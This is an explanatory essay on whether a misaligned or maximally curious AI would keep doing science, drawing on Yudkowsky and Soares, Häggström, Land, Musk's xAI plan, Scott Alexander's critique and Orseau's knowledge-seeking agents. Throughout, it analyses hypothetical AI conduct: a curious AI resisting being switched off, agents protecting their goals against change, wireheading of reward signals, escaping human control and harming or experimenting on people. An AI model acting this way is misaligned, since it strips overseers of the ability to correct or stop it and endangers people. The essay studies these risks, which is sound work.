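The last row can't describe a real AI for long if physics limits how efficient anything can be. The first two rows differ enormously, although the gains shrink in both. Yudkowsky and Soares's superintelligence, which explores for a million years and then stops, is closer to the first row. An AI in the second row would use 91 million galaxies for research, and its period of discovery could last far longer than a million years. Which of these two rows is more realistic depends on how quickly useful knowledge runs out.

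Research also becomes harder to justify as the AI uses up its resources, because there is less left to improve. Once it had turned 99% of its galaxies into paperclips, a discovery could help only with the remaining 1%, so the expected gain per galaxy would have to be about a hundred times greater to justify using the same resources on research. Yudkowsky wonders whether older people tolerate repetition better because they similarly have less time left to use anything new.

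These figures apply to an AI that always wants more paperclips and has better uses for its resources than research, but not to Bostrom's AI, which has finished its 32 paperclips and has no better use for its resources.

### What it costs to wait

Research takes time as well as resources, and because the universe is expanding, delay reduces the number of galaxies the AI can reach. Galaxies are constantly moving beyond the event horizon, which the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) defines as the distance that light leaving now can travel before the end of the universe. Nothing the AI sends out can ever reach a galaxy beyond this horizon. Most of the galaxies in pictures such as the Hubble Deep Field have already crossed it.

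Ord puts the horizon at 16.5 billion light years, with about 20 billion galaxies inside it. Roughly three of them become unreachable every year, a loss of about one part in five billion. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, gives the same figure and argues that the proportion is what matters, so a civilisation has little reason to rush into space.

If the AI delayed its expansion to do more research, it would lose some of the galaxies it could have reached. To make up for a one-year delay, the research would have to raise the AI's expected output by about one part in five billion. With a delay of a million years, the AI would lose about 0.02% of what it could have reached, so the research would have to raise output from the rest by slightly more than that. With a delay of a billion years, it would lose about 20%, and the remaining galaxies would have to be 25% more productive.

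In the cheesecake example, a superintelligence that waited a million years before expanding would lose about 200,000 galaxies out of every billion. The one galaxy it used for experiments would be trivial by comparison. Even so, a million years of research would more than make up for the loss if it improved the cheesecake by 1%.

The AI could avoid most of this loss by sending out probes first, researching paperclips while they travelled, and then transmitting its discoveries to them. In Ord's model of the universe, signals sent at any time in roughly the next ten billion years could still catch up with probes travelling at half the speed of light. The probes could gather matter from distant galaxies and store it until better instructions arrived.

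Before launch, the AI would mainly need to research the probes themselves. The volume of space they can reach grows with the cube of their speed, so probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth as much matter as probes travelling at almost the speed of light. Raising their speed from 50% to 51% of the speed of light would let them reach about 6% more galaxies, which would be worth a delay of nearly 300 million years if there were no quicker way to get the improvement.

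The losses from waiting therefore give the AI very little reason to cut its research short. They mostly affect the order of its research, giving it a reason to study propulsion before cheesecake. Ord cautions that his limits depend on the standard model of cosmology, in which the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. If it doesn't, the limits may not apply, and the AI could have even less reason to hurry.

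### Tyler's objection

Tim Tyler, a critic who debated Yudkowsky online, argued that boredom is useful to almost any agent. Agents often fail at tasks by getting stuck in repetitive loops, and an agent searching a large unexplored space does badly if it keeps returning to the same spot. An AI that has to do science, develop technology and build spaceships would therefore avoid pointless repetition, whatever its ultimate goal. On this view, nobody needs to program boredom into an AI, and we have no special reason to think that an AI without human values would create a dull future.

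Tyler thought Yudkowsky's paperclip maximizer looked free of boredom only because it had run out of things to search for. He also doubted that an AI could finish exploring before it began exploiting, because spreading through the galaxy would itself require enormous experiments that would take a very long time.

Yudkowsky agreed that many different agents would converge on the best solution to the exploration and exploitation problem, but he answered that this solution doesn't produce anything like human boredom. He thought the agents would explore only until they had found something good enough to repeat, which would lead to a future that people would find boring and worthless.

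The two agree that an AI wouldn't waste time repeating failed experiments, but they differ over what it would do when further searching has little to offer. Human boredom would push us to look for something new anyway, whereas the kind Tyler describes would push an AI towards whatever was more productive, which could mean less science. One of his examples is a gold-mining agent that never gets bored of digging holes but does get bored of unprofitable research. A paperclip maximizer with this kind of boredom would eventually tire of physics and go back to making paperclips.

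His point about scale is stronger, at least against the idea that exploration would be brief. According to Ord, a spacecraft travelling between groups of galaxies would have to survive for millions of years and still be able to slow down and build an outpost on arrival. The AI could simulate the journey, but if it didn't trust the simulation, a single full test would take longer than the cheesecake eater's entire period of research.

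## Whether training or intelligence itself would produce curiosity

The paperclip maximizer, the chess robot and the cheesecake eater all study the world as a means to another goal. A misaligned AI might instead want knowledge for its own sake. Some researchers try to build curiosity into AI, but people who expect it to arise without anyone intending it usually give one of two reasons. The first is that training could turn a useful habit of investigating into a final goal, as evolution did in humans. The second is that intelligence itself changes what a mind wants, so a sufficiently intelligent AI would lose interest in paperclips and might come to value thinking or discovery.

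### From useful habit to final goal

In his 2017 essay *Intelligence Reconsidered*, the writer Venkatesh Rao compares thinking to sex and eating. Each has a biological function, but we do it for pleasure. A curious monkey may die on a risky outing, yet the genes behind its curiosity can still spread if its discoveries help its relatives. A behaviour driven by pleasure can continue where it no longer performs its function, as when people have sex with birth control or study prime numbers.

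Rao calls such behaviour "autotelic", meaning it is an end in itself. Functional thinking stops once it has achieved its purpose, but he describes curiosity as an appetite that we can satisfy for a time but never exhaust. An AI with this appetite would have a reason to continue after finishing its useful research. He also thinks interest depends on novelty, which a mind can't create for itself, except perhaps in mathematics. So even an AI that loved thinking would need a supply of new things to think about.

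Training could have a similar effect. In reinforcement learning, an AI tries things, and the training process strengthens whatever led it to the behaviour that earned a reward. Suppose the AI loses 1 point each time it investigates an oddity, and one oddity in five leads to a find worth 10 points. It then gains 1 point per investigation on average. An AI that works this out will investigate every oddity, and so will an AI that simply likes oddities. Both earn the same reward, so this training gives neither an advantage. If only one oddity in twenty later led to such a find, investigating would lose half a point on average. The first AI would then stop investigating, but the second would carry on because it likes oddities.

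More varied training might favour an AI that calculates whether an oddity is worth investigating over one that simply likes oddities, because the second would waste effort on worthless ones. But it might also just refine the liking, so that the AI came to prefer the kinds of oddity that had usually been useful to investigate.

In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that large language models may "get some instrumental strategies mixed into their terminal values", as humans did. If an AI's early training rewarded it for exploring at random, it might develop its own instincts and desires about which information to seek. They also imagine an AI that likes code to use memory elegantly because this taste once served a goal that the AI has since outgrown.

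Human curiosity has several parts, which is one reason Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that training would reproduce it. People feel an impulse to investigate, enjoy following it, and value knowledge. They may also feel kinship with a raccoon fiddling with a sealed container. Yudkowsky and Soares think that enjoying investigation and valuing knowledge are separate from the impulse, so training might produce the impulse alone.

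Whether a drive towards novelty leads an AI to science depends on what the AI counts as new. Yudkowsky imagines aliens for whom a slightly different shade of pixel makes a video game new. An AI like that could play the same game forever without getting bored. An AI trained on problems with checkable answers might similarly acquire a taste for solving puzzles, and take no interest in open-ended questions such as why there are so many species of beetle. So even if training does produce terminal curiosity, the AI's science might still be narrow.

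An AI that came out of training without curiosity probably wouldn't make itself curious. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI that wants only titanium cubes and considers rebuilding itself to pursue happiness. It can foresee that it would be happy and wouldn't want to change back, but it declines because it would make fewer cubes. They think the same reasoning applies to curiosity, because an AI that already investigates whatever is worth investigating has no more reason to make itself enjoy it than people have to take a drug that makes them enjoy opening car doors.

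### Whether the curiosity would last

Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest that an AI with a curiosity drive might replace that drive with a more efficient calculation. This seems to conflict with their own reasoning about titanium cubes and with Bostrom's point that agents have reason to protect their final goals.

The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, explains why an AI considering a new goal would usually keep its present one. The AI has to judge the new goal by its present goal, because it has no other standard at that moment. A paperclip maximizer that considers preserving ecosystems instead will choose whichever option leads to more paperclips, which in most situations means keeping its goal.

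Whether an AI should replace its curiosity drive with a calculation depends on whether it wants discoveries or only has a habit that produces them. Suppose it would make 1,000 paperclips and 100 discoveries with the drive, and 1,200 paperclips and 20 discoveries with the calculation. If it values only paperclips, it should replace the drive. If it values each discovery as much as five paperclips, it should keep the drive, because keeping it is worth 1,500 paperclips and replacing it is worth 1,300. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this in a footnote, where they expect the pressure towards efficiency to apply to AIs that don't otherwise prefer the emotional way of seeking information.

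A curious AI could have one of several final goals, and some would advance science more than others. The table's entries are inferences from the principle that an agent judges changes by its current goals.

| What the curiosity consists of | What the AI would probably do to itself | What would happen to its science |
|---|---|---|
| A habit that serves other goals | Replace the habit with calculation | It continues for as long as it pays |
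| A wish for things to become known | Keep the wish and find better methods | It grows, in whatever subjects the wish covers |
| A wish to investigate in a particular way | Keep both the wish and the method | It continues, perhaps inefficiently |
| A wish for the feeling that discovery brings | Produce the feeling directly | It may stop |

The second row shows that an AI could remove a human-like feeling of curiosity and become a more devoted scientist. For the last row, Yudkowsky and Soares ask why an AI that cared about feeling good would tie that feeling to investigating new things when it could make itself feel good all the time.

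An AI would not always protect its goal. Häggström imagines a stronger AI that can read a paperclip maximizer's code and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximizer refuses, the stronger AI will destroy it and every paperclip it finds. If the maximizer obeys, the stronger AI will maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. Obeying leads to more paperclips, so the maximizer rewrites its goal. A curious AI could lose its curiosity in a similar bargain, though a singleton would have nobody to bargain with.

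A more serious difficulty is that an AI might not know which kind of curiosity it has. Häggström suggests that people try out different aims in life partly because they can't see clearly what their final goals are, or whether they have any. He expects a superintelligent paperclip maximizer to know exactly what it wants, but an AI with a mix of drives left over from training might be more like people in this respect. It could mistake a final goal for an outdated habit and delete it, and would then have no reason to restore it.

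### Many values instead of one score

The example of 1,000 paperclips and 100 discoveries assumes that an AI adds up everything it values into one score. The cyberneticist Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that evolved agents don't work this way. He uses Donald Campbell's term "vicarious selector" for an inner mechanism that rules out a bad action before natural selection can. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry that might have poisoned it. Evolution has added many of these selectors, including brain chemistry that regulates curiosity, fear and attachment. Nothing in the organism combines them into a single measure of value, and the crack of a twig can make fear override whichever selector was guiding behavior a moment before.

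Heylighen thinks a mind with one rigid goal couldn't cope with the real world. He argues that our many values tell us what is relevant, and that without them an agent would have to work out how every possible chain of events would affect its goal. Even in chess, about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns give roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to large language models, and that AIs wouldn't converge on the usual instrumental goals.

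Heylighen's calculation shows that no agent can check every sequence, but an agent may not need to. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the chess program Stockfish beats the best humans without feeling happy or sad about the result. Stockfish can't examine all 10⁸⁸ sequences either. A paperclip maximizer might likewise use rules of thumb to decide what to notice, without valuing those things for their own sake. Heylighen could fairly answer that chess is a closed world, and that rules of thumb that work in one domain often fail in another. So the chess example doesn't settle whether one goal could guide an AI in every situation it would meet.

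Heylighen thinks today's models have only preferences that they acquired from people, because they don't have to keep themselves alive and so have no drives of their own. He doesn't predict that AIs will be curious. But if a later AI did have many values, curiosity could be one of them, and the others would sometimes limit it. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect AIs to have complicated preferences, but unlike Heylighen, they think any method that trains an AI to use scarce resources efficiently tends to make its preferences add up to a consistent score. Such training would reduce inefficiency like that of Omohundro's driver, who wastes fuel circling between three cities.

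How much science the AI does could depend more on how it combines its values than on how curious it is. Suppose it assigns a fixed value to each paperclip and each discovery and tries to maximize the total. It should then devote all its resources to whichever adds more value for the same resources. If discovery adds even slightly less, the AI will do only the research that helps it make paperclips.

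Now suppose that each value matters less the more the AI has already done to satisfy it. If x is the share of resources it devotes to paperclips and y the share for discovery, its score might be 999 ln x + ln y. The best plan then gives one thousandth of its resources to discovery. Ord puts 20 billion galaxies within the event horizon, so discovery would get 20 million of them, even though this AI cares 999 times as much about paperclips. The cheesecake eater, by comparison, used one galaxy in a billion for research.

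### Land's will-to-think

Those who think intelligence itself would change an AI's goals disagree about where the changes would lead. Häggström, crediting a suggestion by Stuart Armstrong, describes an AI's final goal over time as a path through the space of possible goals and asks where such paths can settle. If the orthogonality thesis is right, they can settle almost anywhere. Alternatively, they might settle only at one goal, at one of a few, or never. Whether the AI would pursue open-ended science depends on what it wants once its goal settles or, if its goal never settles, on whether it has to keep learning.

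The British philosopher Nick Land regards Omohundro's drives as the only real final goals because, he argues, nature has never produced a final value except by exaggerating a useful means. He considers the greatest of these drives to be the desire to increase one's own intelligence, which he calls the "will-to-think". He thinks an AI that pursued this without restriction would outcompete one that served a fixed goal.

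Land argues for this with a variation on a well-known thought experiment. In the original, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he can foresee what he would do. Land's pill would make Gandhi far more intelligent, but might also change his values in ways he could understand only after taking it. Refusing this pill would mean trusting something else over intelligence as a guide to doing the right thing. Land thinks this position undermines itself, since anyone who defends it has to do so by thinking.

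Gandhi could instead look for a safer way to become more intelligent, or first try to work out what would count as a change for the better. Relying on thought also doesn't require valuing it above everything else. A paperclip maximizer relies on thought to decide whether the pill would lead to more paperclips, and it can refuse the pill if it wouldn't.

The claim about competition is harder to dismiss. One of Land's defenders adds that a fixed goal is a burden, because an AI has to work out again what counts as a paperclip when its understanding of physics changes. In a close race, even a small burden could decide who wins. A singleton has already won, but the defender argues that it must still repair itself, police its descendants and prepare for threats it can't fully predict. These are good reasons to stay intelligent, but a paperclip maximizer could act on them for the sake of paperclips.

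Another defence is that curiosity seems to grow with intelligence, from the thermostat through the mosquito, the rat and the chimpanzee to the human. But rats, chimpanzees and humans are all mammals and may have inherited their curiosity from a common ancestor. Octopuses, which Rao counts among the curious and playful animals, are better evidence because their ancestors separated from ours more than 500 million years ago. They suggest that evolution tends to produce curiosity along with intelligence, but because they evolved too, they can't show whether intelligence would produce curiosity without evolution.

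If Land is right, a misaligned AI would do a great deal of science. It would study computing, physics and mathematics for as long as doing so could make it more intelligent. But it might study beetles only if that helped it build better minds, much as a paperclip maximizer would study them only if that helped it make paperclips. And if physics limits how intelligent anything can become, the AI could stop doing research once it reached that limit.

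### Minds that never settle

Other writers expect an intelligent mind to keep revising its aims indefinitely. In *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015), David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas reject the usual picture, in which an agent already has its goals and uses intelligence to achieve them. They use "open-ended intelligence" to mean the process that forms agents and what matters to them. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has taken up the idea, emphasising the tendencies to maintain oneself as a distinct individual and to grow beyond what one has been.

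The physicist David Deutsch thinks knowledge grows when minds guess at explanations and criticise them, and that a mind able to create new explanations of any kind can also criticise its own aims. Nobody could fix in advance what such a mind will want, because nobody can predict ideas it hasn't had yet. On this view, an AI creative enough to outdo every human scientist wouldn't remain a paperclip maximizer just because it had started as one.

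These arguments would mainly show that an AI's goals are unstable. An AI that kept changing its aims might become fascinated by beetles and later lose interest, or it might make its own interests narrower. Deutsch's argument comes closest to implying that inquiry would continue, because a mind can revise its aims only while it keeps guessing and criticising. Still, such a mind might spend most of that effort on music or on its own character.

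Whether intelligence produces curiosity also depends partly on how intelligence is defined. Weinbaum and Veitas include openness in their definition, and Rao defines intelligence as "the ability to think interesting thoughts". An AI that wasn't intelligent in these senses might still build probes and settle galaxies. Rao himself describes a "stellar intelligence" that thinks only useful thoughts and gets them over with as quickly as it can.

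### Whether an AI would rethink its goals

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2021 that the usual case for AI risk relies on two different ideas of intelligence. Instrumental intelligence is skill at achieving whatever goals one has. General intelligence covers all the relevant human abilities, and Müller and Cannon think these include reflecting on which goals are worth having. They argue that an AI would need general intelligence to escape human control, but that the orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence.

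Häggström quotes Müller and Cannon on a superintelligent AI that wants to win at the board game Go. People who worry about AI expect it to consider robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or killing everyone to improve its chances. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to suppose that the same AI would never realise that it should reflect on its goals.

Häggström's answer resembles a point Bostrom takes from Hume, that an AI could understand ethics as well as anyone and not be moved by it. Häggström thinks a superintelligence would sometimes reflect on its final goals, though nobody knows how often. He thinks it would rarely change them, because it would judge any change by the goals it already had.

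The philosopher Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, says that an AI could be the best in the world at writing ethics papers while wanting only paperclips. It could presumably also write an excellent essay on the value of discovery without wanting to discover anything. People revise their aims, but Dung suggests that an AI's final goal may be more like our drives for food and oxygen, which we don't revise.

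Häggström admits that his reply is partly circular, since it assumes that an AI can have a stable final goal. The reply would fail if there were objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn, and if learning them compelled the agent to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical of it.

Even if reflection led an AI to the moral truth, the AI might not do broad science. Häggström recalls Bostrom's discussion that if the true morality were to maximise pleasure, a superintelligence would have strong moral reasons to turn as much matter as possible into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. It would need research to find the best design, but could then copy that design everywhere. Reflection would lead to open-ended discovery only if the moral truth included something like a duty to keep discovering.

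### Whether learning requires curiosity

According to Dung, refuting the orthogonality thesis requires showing that an agent can't have, or can't learn, certain abilities without particular final goals. He doesn't discuss curiosity, but it seems more likely than morality to be such a goal, because it has an obvious connection with learning.

Dung's evidence mostly supports the orthogonality thesis. In standard reinforcement learning, designers choose the reward, and AIs have become very good at earning rewards for pointless behaviour, such as moving in circles forever in a video game. But Dung notes that training works badly if rewards are too rare, and he leaves open whether designers could train a superintelligence's wide range of abilities with just any reward. An AI that is rarely rewarded has little to learn from, but a liking for new things might keep it exploring until it finds a reward.

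Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI could calculate which information is worth seeking instead of relying on curiosity. This is more convincing for a finished superintelligence than for an AI still in training, because estimating which information will be useful takes a lot of knowledge. An AI that started with almost none might need a curiosity drive early on, even if it could manage without one later. Whether the drive lasted would then depend on whether discovery had become a final goal by the time the AI could change itself.

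Large language models acquire most of their knowledge by learning to predict text that people have written, as Heylighen explains. A model can therefore learn from that text which kinds of investigation tend to be useful before it has investigated anything itself, an advantage that young animals don't have. It may never need to be curious in order to learn.

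## An AI built to seek knowledge for its own sake

Even if neither training nor intelligence produces terminal curiosity, people could try to build it in. Elon Musk founded the AI company xAI with roughly that aim, and he thinks a curious AI would keep humanity around because people are interesting. Theorists had already studied an idealised agent that wants only knowledge, and their work helps to test his argument.

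### Musk's proposal

At the launch of xAI in July 2023, Musk said that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking" (Fortune, 2023). According to CMSWire, he reasoned that a superintelligence would find humanity "much more interesting than not humanity". He preferred this to programming morality into an AI, which would require someone to decide whose morality to use. He also worried that an AI trained to be good might become the opposite.

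Musk gave a fuller version of the argument on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. He said the company's mission is to understand the universe, and that nothing can do this unless it exists and is curious, so an AI with this mission would want intelligence to last and spread. He said it would also want to know what becomes of humanity, and would find it "much less interesting to eliminate humanity than to see humanity grow and prosper". He called Mars "kind of boring" compared with Earth because it is mostly rocks.

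Musk claimed that trying the plan was better than not trying it, but not that it was certain to work. He also didn't expect people to stay in charge once they had a tiny share of all intelligence. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that Musk would be content with a future of conscious, intelligent AIs whether or not humans survived, though Musk described himself in the interview as very pro-human.

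In August 2026, Musk still held that humanity won't be able to control AI. Știrile ProTV's *Elon Musk, predicție sumbră despre inteligența artificială* reported that he said this to the staff of Cursor, a maker of AI programming tools that his company had bought. He wanted his company, now SpaceXAI, to build technology that would control AI automatically before its rivals did.

### What a curious AI might do with people

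In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander admired the aim of xAI's plan but thought the plan would fail. He pointed out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that this is usually bad for the flies. An AI that found people interesting might find their suffering more interesting than their happiness. It might also make half of them happy and the other half miserable to compare the two.

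Even an AI that was curious to see people flourish would eventually learn what it wanted to know. Scientists have occasionally built colonies of contented rats, observed them, and gone back to less pleasant experiments. Alexander suggested that after a thousand years of studying humans, an AI might prefer to study intelligent lizard-people. It might also care about only part of us, and could grow a trillion fingers in vats if fingerprint formation turned out to be the least predictable thing about humans.

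He himself predicted that the AI would scan everyone, destroy the originals, and run simulations to learn the general principles of intelligent life. It would then lose interest in those too, and take the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator.

Musk gave his best reply when the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel asked why the AI wouldn't find robots more interesting than people. Musk said that eliminating humanity would free up enough material for only a tiny increase in the number of robots, while the AI would lose all the information it could have got from watching humanity develop. The physics supports his first point, since the Earth catches less than one billionth of the sun's light and an AI that left it alone would give up very little energy. A paperclip maximizer would want that energy anyway, because it has no use for people, but a curious AI would have the information from watching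 humanity to weigh against it.

The second half of Musk's argument is weaker, because he was comparing people with more copies of the same robot. Patel suggested a million different kinds of robot, and lizard-people would be a similar alternative. How much information the AI would lose by destroying people also depends on what else it could learn from. If it could simulate people accurately, it would learn little more from real ones. If it couldn't, it would have a reason to keep them, but perhaps in tanks where it could experiment on them. Musk's argument therefore gives the AI a reason not to destroy people hastily, but not a reason to let them prosper. This reason could disappear once the AI understood people, as could the fascination with life that Schmidhuber expects of AIs.

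Patel also objected that humans try to understand the universe without helping chimpanzees to spread. Musk answered that we have set up protected areas for them. Patel's other counterexample was the physicists who made real discoveries while working for the Soviet and Nazi governments. Musk thought such people were often trapped in a system they didn't believe in, but someone can still be rigorous about physics and indifferent to other people.

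### The empty solar system

Alexander's other main objection was that nobody knows how to give an AI the right kind of curiosity. Developers can reward an AI for behaving curiously, but many different goals would produce the same behaviour. He imagined an AI that passes every test, uncovering Mayan cities in Guatemala and sending probes to the icy moons of Neptune. Its real goal might be to know the nature and position of every atom in the solar system. Once it was powerful enough, it might destroy the solar system, because it could know everything about an empty one.

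Another AI might be curious only about things that already exist. It might forbid people to have children, since children would add to what it didn't know. A third might look for complexity and replace people with random noise, which is more complex than they are by some mathematical definitions. Alexander suspected that for most formal definitions of curiosity, some boring object would satisfy the definition better than anything interesting could.

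Alexander thought an AI that follows orders would be safer. Its owner could order it to be curious and then tell it to stop if it started dissecting people, whereas an AI whose only goal was curiosity might ignore the order to stop. He also saw little evidence that training an AI to be good tends to make it bad. If it did, Musk's plan would have the same problem, because training an AI to be curious could produce one that preferred dull things like moon dust to cities.

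The example of the empty solar system has a good reply, though Musk didn't give it. The AI in that example wants to have nothing left to learn, which is different from wanting to learn. An AI that wanted to learn would regard an empty solar system as a disaster. Years before xAI existed, theorists described an agent that draws this distinction.

### Measuring what an agent learns

The computer scientist Laurent Orseau introduced a knowledge-seeking agent in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011). He placed it halfway between two earlier theoretical models, Solomonoff induction and AIXI. Solomonoff induction makes predictions by considering every hypothesis a computer could calculate and giving simpler ones more weight. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, uses similar predictions to choose the actions that should bring it the most reward. Orseau's agent also predicts and acts,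 but it aims to explore its world as well as possible instead of collecting rewards.

In a 2013 MIRI interview, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau explained two advantages of building an agent to seek knowledge. An agent that seeks reward might take control of its own reward signal, as rats do when scientists let them stimulate the reward circuits in their brains. An agent that seeks knowledge can't cheat this way, because it would already know any information it planted for itself. It also has no conflict between exploration and exploitation, because exploring directly serves its goal.

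To build such an agent, someone has to define how much it has learned. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, give the definition from Orseau's later work. The agent assigns each hypothesis about the world a probability w. Its uncertainty, or entropy, is

H = −Σ w log₂ w

where the sum covers all the hypotheses and the result is in bits. An observation leads the agent to revise its probabilities, and its information gain is the fall in uncertainty:

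information gain = H(before) − H(after)

Suppose an agent wants to know how a species of beetle finds its way. It considers only two hypotheses, that the beetle uses the stars and that it uses the Earth's magnetic field, and gives each a probability of 50%. Its uncertainty is exactly 1 bit. It then runs a test that gives the right answer 80% of the time. Whichever answer it gets, it will be 80% sure of one hypothesis, and its uncertainty will be

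−0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.72 bits

so it has gained about 0.28 bits. If it repeats the test, it can expect to gain another 0.18 bits. The second answer might contradict the first and leave it back at 50%, in which case its uncertainty would rise, but on average it would fall. However many tests the agent runs, it can't gain more than 1 bit in total, because that is all the uncertainty it had.

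A test that was right only 60% of the time would provide about 0.03 bits of information. The paperclip maximizer had no use for a test that unreliable, but the knowledge-seeking agent would run it if nothing more informative were available.

### Surprise and noise

Orseau's original agent used surprise as its measure instead, so it looked for observations it had considered improbable. An observation that the agent had given probability p has a surprise of −log₂ p bits. The table compares the two measures for an agent that is still undecided about the beetle.

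| What the agent does | Expected surprise | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Runs a perfect test on the beetle | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Runs the test that is right 80% of the time | 1 bit | 0.28 bits |
| Tosses a coin it knows to be fair | 1 bit | 0 |
| Looks at a screen of a million random black and white dots | 1 million bits | 0 |

An agent can be surprised because it doesn't know which hypothesis is true, or because the outcome is random under every hypothesis. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that in a world without randomness, where only the first kind of surprise is possible, an agent that seeks surprise behaves just like one that seeks information. In a noisy world, the surprise-seeker prefers watching random static on a screen to studying a beetle it could learn about.

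Orseau admitted that his first agent might stare at an untuned television forever. Similarly, in a small simulated world where one square produces random observations, agents that seek surprise get stuck on that square and fail to explore the rest, while an agent that seeks information ignores the noise.

Alexander's AI that replaces people with noise therefore has a counterpart in the theory, but theorists found a way to avoid the problem. An agent that seeks information gains nothing from noise once it recognizes the noise as noise. Orseau also expected such an agent to move between subjects, leaving one source of information to explore elsewhere and coming back later.

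### What such an agent would learn

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, proved that the information-seeking agent eventually learns the truth about its world well enough to predict the consequences even of actions it doesn't take. For example, it might learn what would happen if two planets collided, without making them collide.

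They also proved that the agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. Orseau's example of a trap is a situation where the agent would observe the same thing whatever it did. An agent whose only goal was to predict correctly might enter one, since it would never make another mistake. The information-seeking agent assigns no value to entering the trap because there would be nothing more to learn.

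This answers the example of the empty solar system, which would be this kind of trap. But the proof doesn't show that every curious AI would spare the solar system. Alexander's particle accelerator isn't a trap, and the agent would take the Earth apart to build one if it expected to learn more that way. It would also have a reason to resist being switched off, since it couldn't learn anything afterward.

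These results describe what happens in the long run, which could be very long. They also assume that the truth is among the hypotheses the agent starts with. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that the ideal agents need more than any ordinary computer can provide. For an agent with a finite lifetime, a computer can produce better and better approximations to a nearly ideal plan, but nobody can tell in general when an approximation is good enough. A real AI would have to take shortcuts that the proofs don't cover.

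### The danger of trying everything

Exploring can also be dangerous. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied agents that explore to find more reward. An asymptotically optimal agent is one that, in any computable world, eventually does as well as it can from wherever it has ended up. An agent can meet this requirement only if it never permanently rules anything out.

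Suppose the agent has opened a door 50 times and found nothing. In some possible world with the same history, opening it once more brings the greatest possible reward forever. If the agent never opens the door again, it will do badly in that world, so it has to try a 51st time. The same reasoning applies after the 51st. Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent must carry out every plan a computer could follow, again and again, in any recognisable situation that keeps recurring.

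Some of those plans could destroy the agent. If each attempt has at least a probability ε of destroying it, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. With a risk of one in a million per attempt, the chance of surviving ten million attempts is about one in 22,000. The agent can escape this only if it loses the ability to destroy itself, and Cohen and colleagues count that as being disabled for an advanced agent in the real world. Backup copies wouldn't save it, because deleting them is one of the plans it has to try.

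The theorem assumes that the agent can't find a way to get nearly the maximum reward forever. If it could, it might have no reason to keep exploring. The three best-known agents of this type try everything even without that assumption, and two of them explore by temporarily adopting the knowledge-seeking agent's goal.

One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he would never find out. AIXI can also give up on an unlikely possibility without finding out whether it is true. In the researchers' example, an agent chooses between a safe action that gives half a point each time and another that gives nothing now but might later start giving a full point. At the start, the agent thinks there is a 25% chance that the second action already gives a point, so trying it is worthwhile.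 If the action still gives nothing on the hundredth step, the agent thinks there is only about a 1% chance that it ever will, and it stops trying.

The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that only wants information, because destruction would end its learning. Such an agent has a reason to be careful, though it could still fall into a trap that it had no reason to suspect. Being careful would also leave gaps in its knowledge. If answering a question in physics required an experiment that might destroy the AI and everything it had built, the AI could reasonably leave the question unanswered. A maximally curious AI that survived for billions of years would probably have been cautious in pursuing some of its questions.

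### Whether it would do anything like science

The information-seeking agent would study many subjects that a paperclip maximizer would ignore, such as beetles, fossils, ancient cities and the weather on distant planets. It would study them whether or not they were useful. In this respect it looks more like a human scientist than any of the AIs that study the world to serve some other goal.

An AI that wanted as much information as possible would choose its subjects very differently from a human scientist. Suppose it is undecided between two theories of gravity, and its hypotheses also specify which way up each of a million pebbles on a beach is lying. If all the possibilities are equally likely, it gains 1 bit by settling the question about gravity and a million bits by inspecting the pebbles. Each pebble stays where it is, so inspecting it helps the AI learn which world it lives in, whereas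 coin tosses are just noise. A human physicist would choose gravity, but this AI might survey every beach it could reach, like Bostrom's sand-counting AI.

The agent might still study gravity first, because better physics would help it build better telescopes, faster computers and probes that could reach more beaches. It would therefore have the usual instrumental reasons to develop technology. But unlike a paperclip maximizer, which might study beetles to improve its engineering, this agent would study engineering to learn more about beetles and pebbles.

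Scientists also value explanations. The agent would have them in a sense, because it starts by giving simple hypotheses more weight and so would come to rely on compact laws where they worked. But it wouldn't prefer a discovery that explained many things to an equally large number of unconnected facts. Once it knew the laws of planetary motion, it would lose interest in planets that obeyed them and turn to whatever the laws left open. It also wouldn't care about a dispute between theories that predicted the same observations, since no experiment could reduce its uncertainty. Physicists, by contrast, have argued for a century about interpretations of quantum mechanics, some of which make the same predictions.

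The ideal agent would have no reason to study mathematics. It has unlimited computing power, so it is never uncertain about what follows from what, and proving a theorem about prime numbers would teach it nothing. A real AI would be uncertain about many theorems, but measuring what it learned from a proof would require a different definition of information. Depending on that definition, it might have as little reason to prefer a deep theorem to a trivial sum as it has to prefer learning about gravity to learning about pebbles.

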